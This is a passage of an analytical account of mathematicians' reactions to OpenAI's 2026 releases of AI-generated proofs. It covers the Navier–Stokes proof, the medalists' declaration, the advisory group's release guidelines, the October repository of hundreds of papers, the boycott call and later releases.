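Their brevity is only weak evidence, because careful people would not put an unproven accusation into a joint letter. But the declaration's main argument would read the same if Buckmaster and Alpöge had never worked on fluids. The evidence therefore slightly favors the view that the problem's fame brought so many medalists together and the dispute added to the urgency. Since the proof and the dispute became public within 13 hours of each other, no one can separate their effects cleanly.

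If the dispute did matter, OpenAI's announcement was only one cause of the declaration. Buckmaster's statement came first and shaped how many mathematicians understood the news. If he and Alpöge had accepted a joint release and the two sides had thanked each other publicly, Villani would probably still have wanted to sound an alarm, because he worried about what remains for young people to do. But Maynard might not have felt the same need to act that week.

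### A trigger, but not a sufficient cause

The announcement and the controversy around it very probably determined when the declaration happened, even if someone had already suggested a letter a few days earlier. But they were not enough to cause it on their own.

How people reacted to the announcement depended on what they already believed about mathematics and AI companies. Gowers agreed that mathematics faced a crisis, but he declined to sign the declaration because he saw the crisis differently. The European Mathematical Society shared some of the signatories' concerns and still joined in celebrating the proof.

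The declaration also depended on when the news came. If OpenAI had solved Navier–Stokes a year earlier, before the other results and the months of argument about AI, many of the same people might have seen it as a single astonishing success. Tao, for one, had only recently turned from optimism to concern.

Even without the Navier–Stokes announcement, the medalists would probably have written a similar declaration within a few months, perhaps in November, when the Riemann hypothesis was settled. Mathematicians were already setting up the Association for Human Mathematics before they heard about the proof, and the companies were still working on famous problems.

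## What OpenAI did after the declaration

Soon after the declaration, OpenAI approached several leading mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. The mathematicians preferred to create their own group and, with OpenAI's agreement, formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Martin Hairer, who signed the declaration, and Timothy Gowers, who did not. Hairer wrote that OpenAI's response to the declaration was the original impetus for the group.

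The members take no payment and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public. Hairer still called OpenAI's effort to engage with mathematicians "belated and minimal." He joined partly because he thought refusing would let the company portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites." Jerome Buzzi commented under Hairer's post that OpenAI could easily have hired academics to help it meet academic standards if it had been at all interested. That seems right for citations and exposition, since any competent specialist could have told the company what was missing.

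OpenAI announced the group on September 21 in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. In the same post, it disclosed that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 other long-standing open problems, but it did not publish the solutions. Сизов reported that OpenAI also made clear the group would not advise it on the pace of its internal work in mathematics. The company wanted help with publishing results, but it would still decide for itself which problems to attack and how fast. The medalists had complained about both.

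### What the advisers asked for

The group invited comments from mathematicians, received more than 600, and published its advice on September 29 as AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). Its first request was that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. For companies that already had results, it recommended publishing them as soon as possible, even if nobody yet understood the proofs. It also asked them to:

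- search the literature and cite whoever first had an idea, even if the model found it independently;
- write up each proof as an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction;
- deposit the papers in a repository that no AI company controls;
- publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the cost;
- have a computer check the proofs as far as possible;
- explain how they chose the problems and how many similar ones the model failed to solve;
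- pay for the work of understanding the results, but leave it to existing nonprofits to decide who gets the money.

The mathematician Matteo Capucci (2026) liked the advice, including the remark that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to their best models.

### The repository of October 6

A week later OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems at once. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that they came from the same model as the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, and each result took on average as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all the results came from a single agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), while the Navier–Stokes proof had taken around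 10,000 agents.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. At that rate, all 372 results cost between $37,000 and $372,000, or up to $4 million including the failed attempts, if those were equally expensive. The medalists' phrase "mass production" had been a slight exaggeration in September but was now a fair description.

OpenAI reported full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solutions of special cases for another 27 percent. The full solutions covered 6 percent of the problems the model tried. Some are major theorems, including one about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts are all 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none are above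 7/8 and so, by symmetry, none are below 1/8. Nobody had previously proved a constant upper bound below 1. The usual estimate of the number of primes below $x$ is therefore off by at most about $x^{7/8}$. For example, there are about $10^{38}$ primes below $10^{40}$, and the error is at most about $10^{35}$, or one in a thousand. Within seven weeks, Levent Alpöge superseded this result by proving the full hypothesis.

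Another paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in rational numbers. For example, $y^2 = x^3 - 2$ has the solution $x = 3$, $y = 5$. The proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new papers in the same release, which readers also need to read to understand it.

OpenAI followed some of the group's advice in the release. It published quickly, disclosed how many problems it had tried, kept earlier versions of the papers public and promised to pay for workshops and conferences. It had put 300 main results from 719 papers into Lean, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). But OpenAI used its own repository, and Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

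In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) complained that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate or the procedure. The first complaint is too strong, because 372 results from 4,000 problems means the model produced no result for about nine in ten. His complaint about the procedure was more accurate, since readers could see the model's method in only a handful of cases.

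Within two days OpenAI had removed three papers over a sign error and revised more than a dozen others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics, but authors usually find many of the mistakes before they ask anyone else to read a paper.

### A field "annihilated"

Many mathematicians were impressed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens called the results "almost unbelievable" and expected a massive transformation of research mathematics. Roman Sauer saw that the solutions to two very different problems used one of his own favorite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from another field. He was stunned and called these solutions "deeply creative".

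Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won his Fields Medal for work on phase transitions and signed the declaration, was much more alarmed. He said the release had "annihilated" his research field, according to IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026). He also warned that it could discourage young scholars.

In September the medalists had only predicted that rapid solutions "could destroy fertile ground." Now one of them, Duminil-Copin, was reporting that this had happened to his own field, which is better evidence for the warning than anything in the Navier–Stokes case. He made that judgment within a week of the release, though, when specialists had barely begun to read the papers. His field may stay productive, as research on fluids has, but few of the 372 results are likely to get as much attention as the Navier–Stokes proof did.

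### The call to stop working with OpenAI

On October 7, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), founded the month before, called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao republished the text on his blog as *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026).

The association accused OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's central premise, that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. OpenAI did ignore that request, but the association left out the group's other main point, that companies should release significant results as soon as possible. OpenAI already had more than 100 such results by September 21, and keeping them secret would also have gone against the group's advice.

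Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London defended the quick release, arguing that once a theorem has a proof, it is a waste of resources for people to keep trying to prove it (王, 2026, *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文*). The two weeks before the release support his argument, because mathematicians knew that OpenAI had solved more than 100 problems but not which ones, so anyone working on an open problem had to wonder whether OpenAI had already solved it. Alpöge expected some people to abandon projects because of the release and regretted this, but he thought the release was clearly a momentous event in the history of mathematics.

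Alvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut asked why OpenAI had to publish hundreds of solutions at once. A slower release would have been easier to absorb, but more people would have kept working on problems that were already solved. OpenAI could have avoided much of this trade-off by listing the solved problems on September 21 and publishing the papers later.

Buzzard's argument applies only to results that already exist, so it doesn't justify giving a private model 4,000 open problems. The medalists had objected to this use of problems. OpenAI's spokesperson defended it, telling Nature that the company evaluates and improves its models on hard frontier problems in order to build powerful tools for mathematicians and scientists.

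Later in October, some academic experts helped OpenAI with its next release despite the call for a boycott.

### "Raw research data"

On October 26 OpenAI announced three more results. The first was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. That conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. The second was a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain computing problems are, and the third was a result on the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The model found the local smoothing proof on October 18, 19 days after the advisory group had asked companies to stop.

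In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data." To help people understand them, it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to study the results. The experts recommended three different release strategies. OpenAI credited feedback from the academic communities for the changes in its process.

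This comes close to accepting the medalists' distinction between an answer and understanding. OpenAI had presented a proof in September as a measure of its model's progress, and it now conceded that a correct manuscript leaves much of the scientific work undone. But it described the new approach as an experiment "in this release," without committing to it for later releases, and people outside the company had to do most of the remaining work.

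The comparison with data has a useful precedent in biology. In September, *Open problems, open mathematics*, by the mathematician Antonio Auffinger (2026), had described how scientists in the Human Genome Project agreed to release sequence data rapidly. A later agreement tried to give proper recognition to those who produced the data, and placed duties on producers, users and funders. Auffinger wanted mathematicians to look for something similar, because colleagues had told him they would no longer post their papers online, and he had seen trainees rush theirs out for fear of being beaten to a result. But the biologists were making rules for a project they had chosen to pursue, whereas mathematicians never asked OpenAI to produce these proofs.

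Mathematicians took up the work anyway. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs of that result within days. On November 5, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, led with the headline "Mathematicians race to simplify AI proofs." OpenAI still drew criticism, and that month the Hindustan Times ran an article headlined "OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up."

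### Three releases compared

| | Navier–Stokes, September 8 | Repository, October 6 | Local smoothing, October 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from proof to publication | Three days | Two weeks or more for the results OpenAI had by September 21 | Eight days |
| Exposition | One long paper with a readable introduction and outline | Hundreds of papers, with summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results | A manuscript for outside groups to study and explain |
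| Credit to earlier work | Key references missing at first, added within two days | Varies, and takes a specialist to judge for each paper | Unclear |
| Contact with specialists beforehand | Talks with Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had a competing project | General advice from the advisory group | Outside experts advised on how to release the result |

OpenAI changed most in how it dealt with specialists. In September it spoke to two people whose work its result was about to overshadow, and the talks ended in a quarrel. By late October it was asking experts how to publish a particular theorem, though they had no influence until after the model had found the proof.

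The eight days before the October 26 release gave experts some time to prepare, but far less than mathematicians usually take. Exposition arguably got worse on October 6, when OpenAI published far more papers than anyone could read. Credit is the hardest point to judge. The paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which clearly acknowledges earlier work, but one paper is little evidence of how the other 721 handle credit.

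### November

On November 15 OpenAI started a science blog, promising in *Our new blog for science* to publish researchers' own accounts and to explain how to check results and where methods fall short. That would improve on the Navier–Stokes announcement, which omitted failed attempts. But the company also used the launch to list its recent successes, including Navier–Stokes and the October theorems (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries*, 2026). The advisory group had strongly recommended that companies not use mathematical results to promote their models.

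One of the first posts, listed on OpenAI's *Science* page, describes how GPT-6 Astra helped turn an idea in particle physics into a detailed proof. Customers could already use that model, so other researchers could try the same approach. This way of working is closer to the AI-assisted research that Tao had once hoped would solve Navier–Stokes.

The next day, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offered free access to ChatGPT for up to 200,000 researchers in all fields. The program had begun as a pilot in July, before the dispute, so it was not simply a response to the declaration. The grants cover ChatGPT Plus, an ordinary subscription, but the October 6 papers came from a model that OpenAI had not released, so the program didn't give mathematicians what the advisory group had asked for. But by default OpenAI doesn't train its models on data that researchers share through the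 program. Under those terms, Buckmaster would have had much less reason to ask whether OpenAI's model had learned from his drafts.
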